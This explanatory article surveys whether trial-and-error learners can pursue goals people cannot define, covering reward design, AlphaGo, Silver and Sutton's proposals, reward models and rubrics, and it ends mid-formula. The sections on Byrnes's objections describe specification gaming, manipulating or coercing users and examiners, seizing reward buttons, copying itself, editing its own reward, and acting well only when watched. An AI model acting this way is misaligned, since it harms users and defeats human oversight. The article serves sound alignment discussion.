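# Can learning systems pursue outcomes that humans cannot define as good?

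## Trial-and-error learning and four ways of lacking a definition of good

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, called an agent or a learner, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Its task is to find ways of acting that maximize the total reward.

Other branches of machine learning use worked examples. For instance, people label thousands of photographs, and the program learns to reproduce the labels. A reinforcement learner gets rewards instead of right answers to copy. Engineers can train a program to play the board game Go by giving it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without knowing the winning moves themselves, so the program can learn to play better than they do.

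Trial-and-error learning works well when people don't know how to reach a goal, but someone still has to decide what earns the reward. People often want results that they cannot describe, assess or agree on. Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns by maximizing a numerical reward can still reach good outcomes in these cases.

### The learning loop

A learner's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In the simplest systems the policy rests on a table with one entry for each action. The entry is an estimate of the reward that the action brings, and the learner usually takes the action with the highest entry. After each try it corrects that entry:

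new estimate = old estimate + step × (reward − old estimate)

The step is a fraction between 0 and 1. The estimate rises when the reward is above it and falls when the reward is below it, so over many tries it ends up close to the action's average reward. A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate might never return to a good action that started badly, so the learner occasionally picks an action at random. When an attempt consists of many actions, as in a board game, the learner can correct each estimate towards the total reward from that point to the end, so that a move with no immediate reward still gets credit for a win it led to.

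Suppose a town council has to choose between two bus plans. Plan X has an average journey of 20 minutes and a longest journey of 60. Plan Y has an average of 25 minutes and a longest of 35. A learner can run either plan in a simulator and record every journey. Shorter journeys are better, so the reward will be a number of minutes with a minus sign in front, and the council has to decide whether that number is the average, the longest or some other figure.

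Suppose both estimates start at zero, the step is one half, and the learner runs each plan three times. If the reward is minus the average journey, the estimate for plan X goes from 0 to −10, then to −15, then to −17.5, approaching −20. If the reward for the same six runs is instead minus the worst journey, the estimate for plan X goes from 0 to −30, then to −45, then to −52.5.

| Plan | Average journey | Worst journey | Estimate after three runs, reward = −average | Estimate after three runs, reward = −worst |
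|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 min | 60 min | −17.5 | −52.5 |
| Y | 25 min | 35 min | −21.9 | −30.6 |

In the fourth column plan X has the higher estimate and the policy settles on X, while in the last column it settles on Y. Only the reward differs between the two columns; the learner, the correction rule and the experience are the same. In each case the learner found a plan for reaching the goal that the reward set.

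The council still has to make a choice if it combines the two measures. Suppose the reward gives weight *w* to the average and 1 − *w* to the worst case. Plan X's weighted time is then 60 − 40*w* minutes and plan Y's is 35 − 10*w*, so the reward favors X only when *w* is above five sixths. The journey records, however many there are, cannot determine whether *w* should be above or below that value.

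The same thing happens with data from real cities. In *Smart Transportation Without Neurons*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) had a learner design a new metro line for Xi'an and another for Amsterdam, station by station, using the same kind of correction rule. They trained it under four rewards. One counted all the travel demand that the new line met, two favoured an even spread across five groups of neighbourhoods sorted by house price, and the last counted only demand from the cheapest fifth. Under the total-demand reward, expensive neighbourhoods did better than cheap ones, especially in Amsterdam, where expensive housing fills the centre. The even-spread rewards narrowed the gap, but the stronger of the two met less total demand as a result. In Xi'an, a line drawn for the poorest neighbourhoods also served the others, whereas in Amsterdam, where the poorest live apart in the south-east,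 they were nearly the only ones to gain. A council can use these results to see what each goal sacrifices in each city, but it still has to choose between the goals.

### Four things that "cannot define as good" can mean

Mathewson (2024) argues in *The Reward Problem* that researchers often confuse the problem of how to maximise a given reward with the problem of where the reward comes from, and have spent far too little effort on the second. A reward usually comes from a specification, which is a written definition of the goal that is exact enough to compute a reward from. For example, "minimise the average journey" is a specification, but "give the town a good bus service" is too vague to be one. People can lack a specification for quite different reasons, and a remedy that works in one case may be useless in another.

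In the mildest case, which barely counts as lacking a definition of good, everyone agrees on the goal and can measure it, but nobody knows how to reach it. A town that wants to carry as many passengers as possible with the buses it owns is in this position. *AlphaTransit* (Poudel, Swaminathan and Li, 2026) addresses this problem for Bloomington, a city with 16 bus routes. Sixteen routes of up to 14 stops each, all starting from the central hub, allow about 10^82 different networks, too many to check one by one. The system adds one stop at a time, uses learned estimates to look ahead, and receives its reward only after the network is complete and a simulated morning rush hour has run. With 30 per cent of all trips assigned to buses, its network carried 54.6 per cent of potential passengers, compared with 42.8 per cent for the city's actual routes. The comparison somewhat favours the system,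 because the city's planners were also considering equity, coverage and a budget.

Boston's school buses are a similar case, though the method was conventional optimisation, not trial-and-error learning. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the new algorithm needed 530 buses, down from 650 when planners worked by hand. The district took 50 buses off the road in the first year and saved about $5 million, while the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

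Even a goal of this sort usually reaches the learner in altered form. Poudel and colleagues used a reward that adds up seven terms, among them coverage, with a weight of 60, and waiting time, with a penalty of 20. They note that planners with other goals can set other weights, and that the sum leaves out equity, accessibility and reliability. Such a reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of what people care about. Michailidis and colleagues likewise used house prices as a proxy for how well off a district is. Most rewards are proxies to some degree, and much depends on how far the learner can increase one before further increases stop serving the real goal.

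A goal can also be familiar but hard to define. After a week of riding, people can tell whether a bus network is easy to get around on. If asked for a formula, they will mention fewer changes, shorter waits or a memorable timetable, but none of these fully captures what they mean. If the council rewards fewer changes, the learner may settle on a few long, winding routes that passengers would not find easy. Mathewson finds the same problem in a program that Sony AI trained to race cars in the video game Gran Turismo. The designers rewarded progress round the track, and the program learned to follow closely behind a fast opponent, which earned the reward without risking a collision. They realized that overtaking needed its own reward only after they saw this. For these unstated goals, the natural remedy is to ask people to judge results instead of defining the goal. A reward model, a program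 trained to predict those judgments, may stand in for the people.

That remedy assumes that the verdicts are sound, but sometimes people cannot reliably judge a result even when they can see it. Poudel and colleagues point out that a bus route extension which looks useful by itself can overload a transfer stop or duplicate another route. Of the two networks they compare, one reaches 138 of Bloomington's 143 mapped junctions over 142 kilometres of route and the other reaches 117 over 121 kilometres. In simulation, the smaller network carried about 10 per cent more of its potential passengers and needed fewer buses. A councillor looking at the two maps could easily prefer the larger one, though nobody tested actual councillors. A simulator can correct that mistake here. No such check exists for a plan whose main effect is on where people choose to live over the next thirty years, and a learner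 rewarded by the council's approval would learn to produce maps that councillors like.

In the remaining case, people still disagree after they have accepted the same evidence. A resident on the edge of town who faces the 60-minute journey and a resident of the centre who gains five minutes a day can accept every figure in the table for plans X and Y and still want different plans. Human Transit's *Basics*, a guide from the consultant Jarrett Walker's firm, describes this conflict as a choice between ridership, which means running buses where most people will use them, and coverage, which means running some buses nearly everywhere. Within a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other, and the guide tells cities that "there is no technical answer." Reno settled on 80 per cent for ridership and 20 per cent for coverage, the most lopsided split Walker had seen, according to Streetsblog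 (2013). Walker deliberately never recommends the numbers. Walker's *Purpose-driven public transport* offers a way to quantify the trade-off and leaves the choice to elected officials.

In Boston, the same researchers worked on both problems, and this one proved much harder than the search for routes. After cutting the number of buses, they helped the district look for better school start times. Teenagers do badly with early starts, and elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods were starting later than those in poorer ones. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a reform that put pupils' health first. To keep transport costs down, the district's plan moved many younger children to earlier start times. CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* describes parents angry that some elementary schools would open about two hours earlier. WGBH (2017) reported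 that earlier dismissal would also leave families paying for more after-school care. The superintendent shelved the plan before the end of the month.

It is hard to say how much of that was disagreement about ends. The survey that Bertsimas and colleagues used found that parents' first choices varied widely even within a single school, which suggests that no timetable could have pleased everyone. Ito, of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article that backed the protesters and blamed the priorities officials had set rather than the algorithm. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes meeting the researchers and coming to think that most people would have judged the new schedule better on the whole had they understood what it was for. Nearly all the protesters in a photograph that the researchers produced were white, in a system where white families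 made up about 15 per cent. But Ito also doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. Some of the quarrel, then, came from missing information and some from opposed interests. A goal is contested in the strict sense only if people still disagree after seeing the same results, and nobody in Boston tested whether they would.

### Whether a disputed goal has a right answer

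Suppose the town does run it, and the residents split evenly even though everyone has studied plans X and Y and understands the figures. One reading is that half of them are mistaken, as people can be mistaken about a sum, and that one plan really is better whether or not anybody can prove it. Another is that "the better plan" has no settled meaning in this town until the residents give it one. The planners' remark that there is no technical answer fits both readings, because it only rules out an answer in the bus data.

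Whether a right answer exists affects what a learning system could achieve. If there is one, more evidence, longer argument or a more capable learner might get closer to it, and a town could agree unanimously and still be wrong. If there is none, the learner has nothing to discover. The town can still decide, for instance by a vote, although with three or more plans, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A learner can then be trained to carry out the town's decision, but more training would not show that the decision was right.

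There are six main views on what trial and error can achieve in these conditions. The most confident is that a measurable reward is enough, because a learner that pursues it in a rich enough world will pick up whatever abilities the task demands. A more modest view requires only that people recognise a good result when they see one, and uses their judgments as the reward. Some researchers who study search think the objective itself is the obstacle, and that people reach the most ambitious results by collecting whatever is new and interesting. Others accept that people will go on disagreeing and would rely on a fair procedure instead of agreement. A fifth group believes that a machine can infer the good from what people do and say, even though none of them could state it. Sceptics reply that where values are truly contested there is nothing definite to infer, so a learner can only end up with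 somebody's choice.

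## The view that a measurable reward is enough

David Silver and Richard Sutton have made the fullest case for this view. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton, of the University of Alberta, won computing's Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. Both expect a learner that acts, measures what happens and tries again to go well beyond anything people can teach it. Most of their writing is about how capable such a learner could become. They say much less about what people should reward it for, which is where their critics mostly start.

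### One goal and many abilities

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, hypothesises that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve to maximise reward in some environment. One example is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. It has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff about them so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. It has no separate goal for memory or social skill. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need language to predict a mess from what people are saying, and tact to persuade young children to make less mess.

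A simple reward can therefore require complex abilities if the environment is complex enough. "Reward is enough" adds that this may be true of many different simple rewards. This is a claim about where intelligence comes from, and it leaves open whether the result is good for anyone except the learner. Bluffing, for example, benefits the squirrel at its neighbours' expense. The kitchen robot's reward is also less simple than it looks. A footnote suggests measuring cleanliness "by occasional human inspection", which makes someone's opinion of a clean kitchen part of the measurement. The hypothesis also assumes that a goal can be expressed as a single number, which is true only of preferences that meet certain consistency conditions.

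### Move 37

The best evidence for the view comes from Go. AlphaGo first learned to imitate people by studying their games, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) describes. Silver's team trained one network on about 30 million positions to predict a strong player's next move. They improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning, and trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the program used move predictions to choose candidate moves, searched ahead from them, and used the second network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

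AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in Seoul in March 2016 and won by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players traditionally thought gave away too much territory. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in ten thousand. Its search favoured the move anyway because the positions that followed looked more likely to end in a win, and AlphaGo won the game.

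In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues removed the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random play. A single network looked at a position and produced two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a forecast *v* of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and these gave a better set of move probabilities, π. It played on in this way to the end of the game and recorded the actual result, *z*, as +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

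(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

together with a small term that keeps the network's internal weights from growing too large. The squared part pulls the forecast towards the true result, and the sum pulls the network's move probabilities towards those that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to learn from. Apart from the rules, the only information that enters from outside is who won.

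After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network that trained for 40 days beat a much stronger version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

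In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) conclude from results like these that a system cannot learn a strategy that an expert underrates if the expert scores its actions before anyone has seen the consequences. They call this kind of scoring "human prejudgement" and say that it usually limits performance. An expert scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time, for example, would very likely have given Move 37 a low score.

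### Discoveries with a fixed test

Sutton applied the lesson beyond games in a June 2026 talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as three steps: produce variations, evaluate them, and keep the ones that work. Systems that only imitate their training material can produce variations but can't evaluate them. They may produce a new idea, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost." Sutton counted AlphaGo, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and the coding tool Claude Code among the programs capable of real discovery, because each has some way of distinguishing better results from worse ones.

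Mathematics has a particularly strict test for proofs, the formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned with such a checker. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then, Silver and Sutton report, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

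In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in the formal language Lean. The checker determines whether the proof is correct, regardless of its style. The role of trained reward is harder to isolate than in AlphaProof, because Claude is a large language model that learned from an enormous body of human writing before reinforcement learning. The proof is strong evidence that a machine can find what people could not when a reliable test exists, but much weaker evidence that reward alone would have been enough.

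In Go and in formal mathematics, people fixed the test before the search began, and the learner could not change it. They could not have described the winning move or the finished proof, but they knew what would count as one. These successes are the mildest kind, in which people know the goal and lack only the means, as when they search for a bus network that carries more passengers. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this type never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones with "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". The Decoder calls it an open question how far Sutton's account reaches beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks.

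Silver is now trying to cross that gap. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, in what was then Europe's largest seed round (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). By September, four of his former DeepMind colleagues had joined, including Junhyuk Oh, who was one of the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Sequoia's investor announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that learns everything from the consequences of its own actions, without imitating anyone, "in a world built to teach it." In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said that such a system should discover new forms of government and economics.

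### Grounded signals and the two-level reward

Silver and Sutton begin their answer to ill-defined rewards with grounded signals, which are measurements of what happened in the world after the learner acted. Examples include an exam result, a heart rate, a carbon dioxide level and the strength of a new material. People's reports can also count if they describe a consequence. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty has given a grounded signal, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake has prejudged it. They list dozens of candidates, from profit and error rates to hunger and "likes", and conclude that a learner connected to the world will have enough things to measure.

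A learning system will, if anything, have too many measurable signals that could serve as its reward, and somebody has to choose among them. A learner that maximised a single signal would also be hard to direct towards whatever its user wanted. Silver and Sutton therefore outline a reward with two levels.

At the lower level, a user states a broad goal such as "improve my fitness". A neural network combines that request, the user's later conversation and the available measurements into one number, which is the learner's reward. For fitness, the number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's marks in Spanish exams. The learner then learns by trial and error to increase that number, and no one judges its individual actions.

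At the upper level, the user says now and then how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network that computes the reward. If *w* stands for the network's settings, the arrangement is

lower level: find the policy π(*w*) that earns the most reward under *w*

upper level: find the *w* for which the user is most satisfied with π(*w*)

Suppose the reward for fitness is the number of steps in thousands, plus the hours of sleep, minus half the resting heart rate. A programme of long evening runs gives 12,000 steps, 6 hours of sleep and a heart rate of 58, so it scores 12 + 6 − 29 = −11. A programme of daytime walks gives 8,000 steps, 8 hours and a heart rate of 60, and scores −14, so the learner recommends the runs. After a fortnight the user complains of exhaustion, and the network triples the weight on sleep. The runs now score 1 and the walks 2, so the learner recommends the walks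 instead. The user never had to write a formula for fitness, and a single complaint redirected a learner that might be taking in measurements every minute. Silver and Sutton think the main attraction is that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning.

The proposal also gives up some of the independence from human opinion that made Go such a good example. According to a footnote, the user's feedback could be treated as the real reward, and grounded signals such as heart rate as a means of raising it. The user would judge a whole programme after its consequences, which avoids the ceiling that prejudgement sets. But the test would then be within the learner's reach, because the learner can influence a person's satisfaction, whereas it cannot change how a Go game is scored.

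### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give this kind of learner safe motives, rejects the plan in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that future systems learning mainly from experience could far exceed human abilities, but denies that anyone knows how to make such a system care about what its users want. He sets aside cases where people's intentions are confused and argues that the plan fails even when the goal is perfectly clear.

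A measurable reward can fail when the learner earns it by means nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. A well-known example is a program that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners and collected points by spinning its burning boat in circles instead of following the course. Byrnes points out that if the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, a capable learner could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could increase hours of sleep by drugging the user. A learner rewarded for Spanish exam marks could bribe or threaten the examiner.

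Byrnes thinks that adjusting the mixture of signals does not help if every mixture has this defect. He imagines a system that can weight a hundred different measurements and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because even a clever method of choosing the weights would still produce a bad reward. Satisfaction reports are open to the same abuse, since the learner can get good ones by pressuring or manipulating people. Byrnes supports his view with examples and challenges readers to write down a reward that he cannot break. He does not prove that no safe mixture exists, and he says that a solution probably does. His argument does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found it, and experiments with far weaker learners have already measured proxies going wrong under hard optimisation.

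Byrnes's other objection would apply even to a perfect reward. Like the simple bus learner, a capable learner chooses by consulting its estimates, but these come from a network that also produces estimates for situations the learner has never met. Training brings the estimates close to the reward where the learner has experience. They can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, where an inventive learner spends much of its time. The next reward usually corrects the error, but the correction comes too late if the error led the learner to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward.

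He finds the clearest example in people. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug, even though it would be intensely rewarding to the brain, because taking it conflicts with what they have learned to value. Some who are already addicted take naltrexone, a medicine that blunts the effect of opioids, and so in a sense change their own reward. This is admirable from the person's point of view, but to whoever designed the reward, it means the learner has begun to act on values of its own.

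Developers currently deal with both problems by training a system, watching it, switching it off when it misbehaves and changing something. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to be profitable, for quite a while. He argues that it will stop working once a learner plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle, and that a learner with the wrong goal will then have a reason to look well behaved.

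### Replies to Byrnes

Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this. They discuss the thought experiment of a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole Earth into them. With a two-level reward, they write, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that. They compare this with the way people set targets for one another and revise them when someone games the system, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment." Silver also said, in a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, that the system would move to a different combination of signals as soon as it began to cause distress, but he added that he did not claim to have the answers.

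This is a good reply for many ordinary tasks. A person whose fitness plan is exhausting them will complain within weeks, the harm is reversible, and the designer does not have to foresee every mistake. The reply gets weaker as the learner gains control over the signs of distress, and it helps little when distress appears only after the damage is done. Silver and Sutton also point out that experience in the physical world takes time. Drug trials, for example, cannot finish overnight, and this may limit how fast such systems improve. Slower improvement would give people longer to notice a problem, provided they are able to recognize it.

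In the WIRED interview, Silver also suggested watching how learners behave in simulation. Developers can put a system in a situation where it would benefit from cheating or hurting others, and change the training if they dislike what they see. They would have caught the burning boat this way. But the method depends on how closely the simulation resembles the world, and McGill University course slides based on *Reward is Enough* describe most of the environments used in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough" for the hypothesis to apply. The method also depends on a learner behaving the same way when it can tell that it is in a simulation, and Byrnes expects a capable planner to stop doing so.

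A reader commenting on Byrnes's post gives a different reply. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, became superhuman in games where cheating was practically impossible. Outside games, the reader argues, a learner that can cheat will do so and stop improving, producing scientific papers that impress people but fail under scrutiny. If so, companies will have to solve specification gaming before they can build anything very capable, and the dangerous systems Byrnes describes may never be built in that form.

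Byrnes answers that companies could build very profitable systems with a much cruder method. They would give a person a reward button and tell them to press it only once they are sure they will not regret it. Someone who asks for a billion dollars can check the bank account and wait a year before pressing it. People can also tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He thinks this would work until a system became able to seize the button. But he does not think it would work for research on AI safety, because there the system would earn its reward for convincing people, and experts in that field have long disagreed about which arguments are sound.

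This exchange shows more clearly than the paperclip example where a measured reward can be trusted. An outcome makes a good reward if people can check it afterwards, easily and without being fooled, even if nobody understands how the learner reached it. People can check some goals much sooner and more reliably than others, and a new form of government would be one of the hardest.

### A reward for better government

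Silver and Sutton's list of signals includes income, productivity, health metrics and economic indicators, and a government could be rewarded on any of them. If a learner devised a tax system that raised incomes in every district and left no one worse off, nobody would need to weigh one district's gain against another's. Boston's cut in school buses came close to this kind of gain. A form of government nobody has thought of might also offer such gains, as move 37 did.

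New constitutions are also hard to test. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to learn Go, but the world has only about two hundred countries, and a constitution's effects take decades to appear. Nearly all the learning would have to happen in simulation, where how content the simulated citizens are under a new constitution would depend on what the programmers assumed about people.

Most proposals would also help some people at others' expense, so the reward needs a way to weigh the gains against the losses. The two-level scheme leaves this weighing to the satisfaction reports, but its examples have only one user. Suppose equal numbers of people live in the centre of a town and on its edge, and they rate two bus plans out of ten. The centre gives plan X a 9 and plan Y a 6, while the edge gives X a 3 and Y a 5. Average satisfaction is 6 for X and 5.5 for Y, so a network adjusted to raise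 the average will favour X, while one adjusted to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group will favour Y. The council must therefore still choose between the average and the worst result, as it did with journeys.

Somebody would also have to decide whose reports count and when to collect them. In Boston's dispute over school start times, a reward network trained on the School Committee's reports would have learned the opposite lesson from one trained on the protesting parents' reports, and neither would have included reports from pupils ten years later. Governments also influence what people hear and expect, so a learning system in charge of a government could use schools and the news to raise reported satisfaction without improving anybody's life. This is a milder and more familiar form of Byrnes's problem of forced good reports.

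*The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) argues against centralised control based on fear and in favour of decentralised cooperation, for AI as for people. This suggests one way out, which is to replace a single reward for everyone with a separate learner for each person, answering to that person alone, and let the learners bargain. That suits fitness and Spanish, where one user's goal rarely gets in the way of another's. It suits government less well, because a government makes rules that bind people who would have chosen differently. The town cannot run plans X and Y with the same buses, and what each side gets from bargaining depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the present timetable stays by default, those who benefit from it have little to lose by refusing a deal.

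## The view that people need only recognise a good result

Passengers can recognise a bus network that is easy to use even if they cannot define one. Some researchers think such judgements are all a learning system needs from people, even for goals that nobody knows how to reach.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues built a research plan on this idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", as with Byrnes's umbrella. Because people judge only the outcome, the learner has to work out which of its actions produced it. It can therefore succeed in a way that none of its judges would have suggested, as AlphaGo did with move 37.

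Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to the assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a bridge will hold would find it as hard to judge the answer "yes" as to answer the question. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because following an explanation usually takes less work than producing one.

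### The backflip experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes the best-known demonstration, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. The robot starts by moving at random. From time to time, the program shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the one that comes closer to a backflip. They can also call the two equal or say that they cannot compare them. The reward model, here a neural network, learns from these choices, and the robot trains to earn the rewards it predicts. As the robot improves, the person compares newer clips.

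OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the move from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, it gathered about 70 hours of experience in a fast simulator. To reduce the number of comparisons needed, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

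Defining a good backflip was challenging but possible. The researchers, who supplied the 900 judgments themselves, also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a term that included the robot's height. The robot trained with this reward also did a backflip, but OpenAI found it much less elegant. The experiment therefore shows that comparing results can be quicker and work better than defining the goal, but for a goal that people could define, if imperfectly.

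The team also needed tasks where they could measure success. They took eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the learner, and paid contractors to compare clips instead. After 700 comparisons, the learners nearly matched others that had received the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing.

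### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model gives every result a number, *r*. It treats a person's choice between two results, A and B, as partly a matter of chance:

probability that the person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal numbers give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. For a video clip, *r* is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment of the clip. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means reducing

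− Σ log (probability that the model gave to the option the person chose)

Suppose a passenger tries out three bus networks in a simulator. She prefers A to B on eight trips out of ten, and B to C on two trips out of three. A probability of 0.8 requires a lead of 1.39, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)) = 0.8, and a probability of two thirds requires 0.69. If C's number is 0, then B's is 0.69 and A's is 2.08. Although nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that she should prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.08)), or about 89 per cent.

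The learner then trains on *r* as it would on any other reward, receiving 2.08 for proposing A and 0.69 for proposing B. A real reward model computes *r* from the features of a result, so it can also score a network that no passenger has tried. The method depends heavily on these extrapolated scores. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the learners did.

Only the differences between the numbers have meaning, because adding 100 to all three would leave every prediction unchanged. The comparisons can therefore show that A is the best of the three, but not whether A is good enough to build.

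### Written criteria and a model to apply them

Developers later trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, on human preferences. A single verdict on a long answer doesn't show which parts were good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from overall verdicts to rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria that a judge can apply one at a time. The judge is now usually another language model. Using a model to apply a rubric has become common for work with no single correct answer to check against, such as fiction, advice and research reports.

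Somebody has to write a rubric's criteria, which brings back part of the definition that comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. A program can do some of that work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained one model to write criteria for each request and another to apply them in choosing between two answers. Both models earned a reward when the choice matched a recorded preference. The criteria therefore come from comparisons, and people can read them, unlike the internal settings of a reward model.

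Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, went further and trained a model without human feedback or a stronger model to teach it. They first checked whether a model can recognise better writing than it usually produces. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote several stories for each prompt and chose one by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, preferred the chosen stories to ones Qwen had written in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for a model twice the size.

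The researchers used this advantage to train the model. For each of 200 prompts, the model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion was the share of the other seven stories that it beat. The researchers began with a single criterion, whether the story did what the prompt asked, and added another every 100 training steps until there were 13, ending with originality. The newest criterion carried half the weight, and the older ones shared the rest.

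For example, suppose the third criterion has just been added, and a story beats five of its seven rivals on following the prompt, four on plot and six on character. Its reward is ¼ × 5/7 + ¼ × 4/7 + ½ × 6/7 = 0.75.

The schedule is meant to keep changing the training target. When the researchers trained on one criterion alone, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. The order of the criteria seems to matter little, since three random orders did as well as or better than the researchers' own, which went from basic skills to finer ones.

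The main baseline, an earlier method called Rubrics as Rewards, keeps the whole rubric fixed and gives each story an absolute score. The researchers tried nine learning rates for it and used the best. On FictionBench, a test of short fiction, the new method's stories beat the original model's 73.9 per cent of the time, against 57.5 per cent for the baseline. Different judges produced the paper's headline figures:

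| Result | What it compares | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| 73.9% win rate on FictionBench | Trained model and original, 40 pairs of stories | GPT-5.2, seven verdicts on each pair |
| 70.5% preference | Trained model and original, 500 pairs of stories | Three professional annotators |
| 14.6% gain on HealthBench | Trained model's score and original's | A model applying written medical criteria |

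The human result is the most important of these, because a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts might have learned only to write what AI judges rate highly. The annotators didn't know which model had written which story, and they showed no significant preference for longer ones. All three agreed on 70.8 per cent of the pairs. But the annotators compared the trained model only with the original, so the evidence for its advantage over the fixed rubric comes only from AI judges. The AI verdicts were also mixed. On another fiction test, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories in 59 per cent of direct comparisons, but gave them slightly lower scores than the original's when it marked each story separately.

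The trained model also had plenty of room to improve. It still lost 60 per cent of its contests with an untrained model twice its size, and 72 per cent against one more than three times its size. The experiment shows that a model can get closer to the best it can recognise, but not how far that process can go.

On HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions, the new method gained 14.6 per cent and the fixed-rubric baseline 8.26 per cent. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had checked, the new method gained 25.38 per cent and the baseline 7.53 per cent. Motwani and colleagues also separated the effects of comparing answers and of adding criteria gradually. In fiction, comparison alone raised the win rate to 69.6 per cent. In health, adding criteria gradually, with absolute scores instead of comparisons, came within about a point of the full method on the whole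 test. They suggest that a judge can check directly whether a reply meets a medical criterion, such as listing a treatment's side effects, whereas plot is easier to judge by comparison.

The two tests also differ in how much of the result the judge sees. A reader who enjoys a story has experienced the result, but a model that marks health advice is given only the advice, with no information about how the patient fared. Silver and Sutton would call the model's mark a prejudgement.

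### What a judge has to be able to do

Motwani and colleagues give a formula for how much a judge can contribute. Suppose a learner produces two results and keeps the one that the judge prefers. Compared with keeping either at random, the expected gain in quality is

gain = average difference in quality × judge's skill

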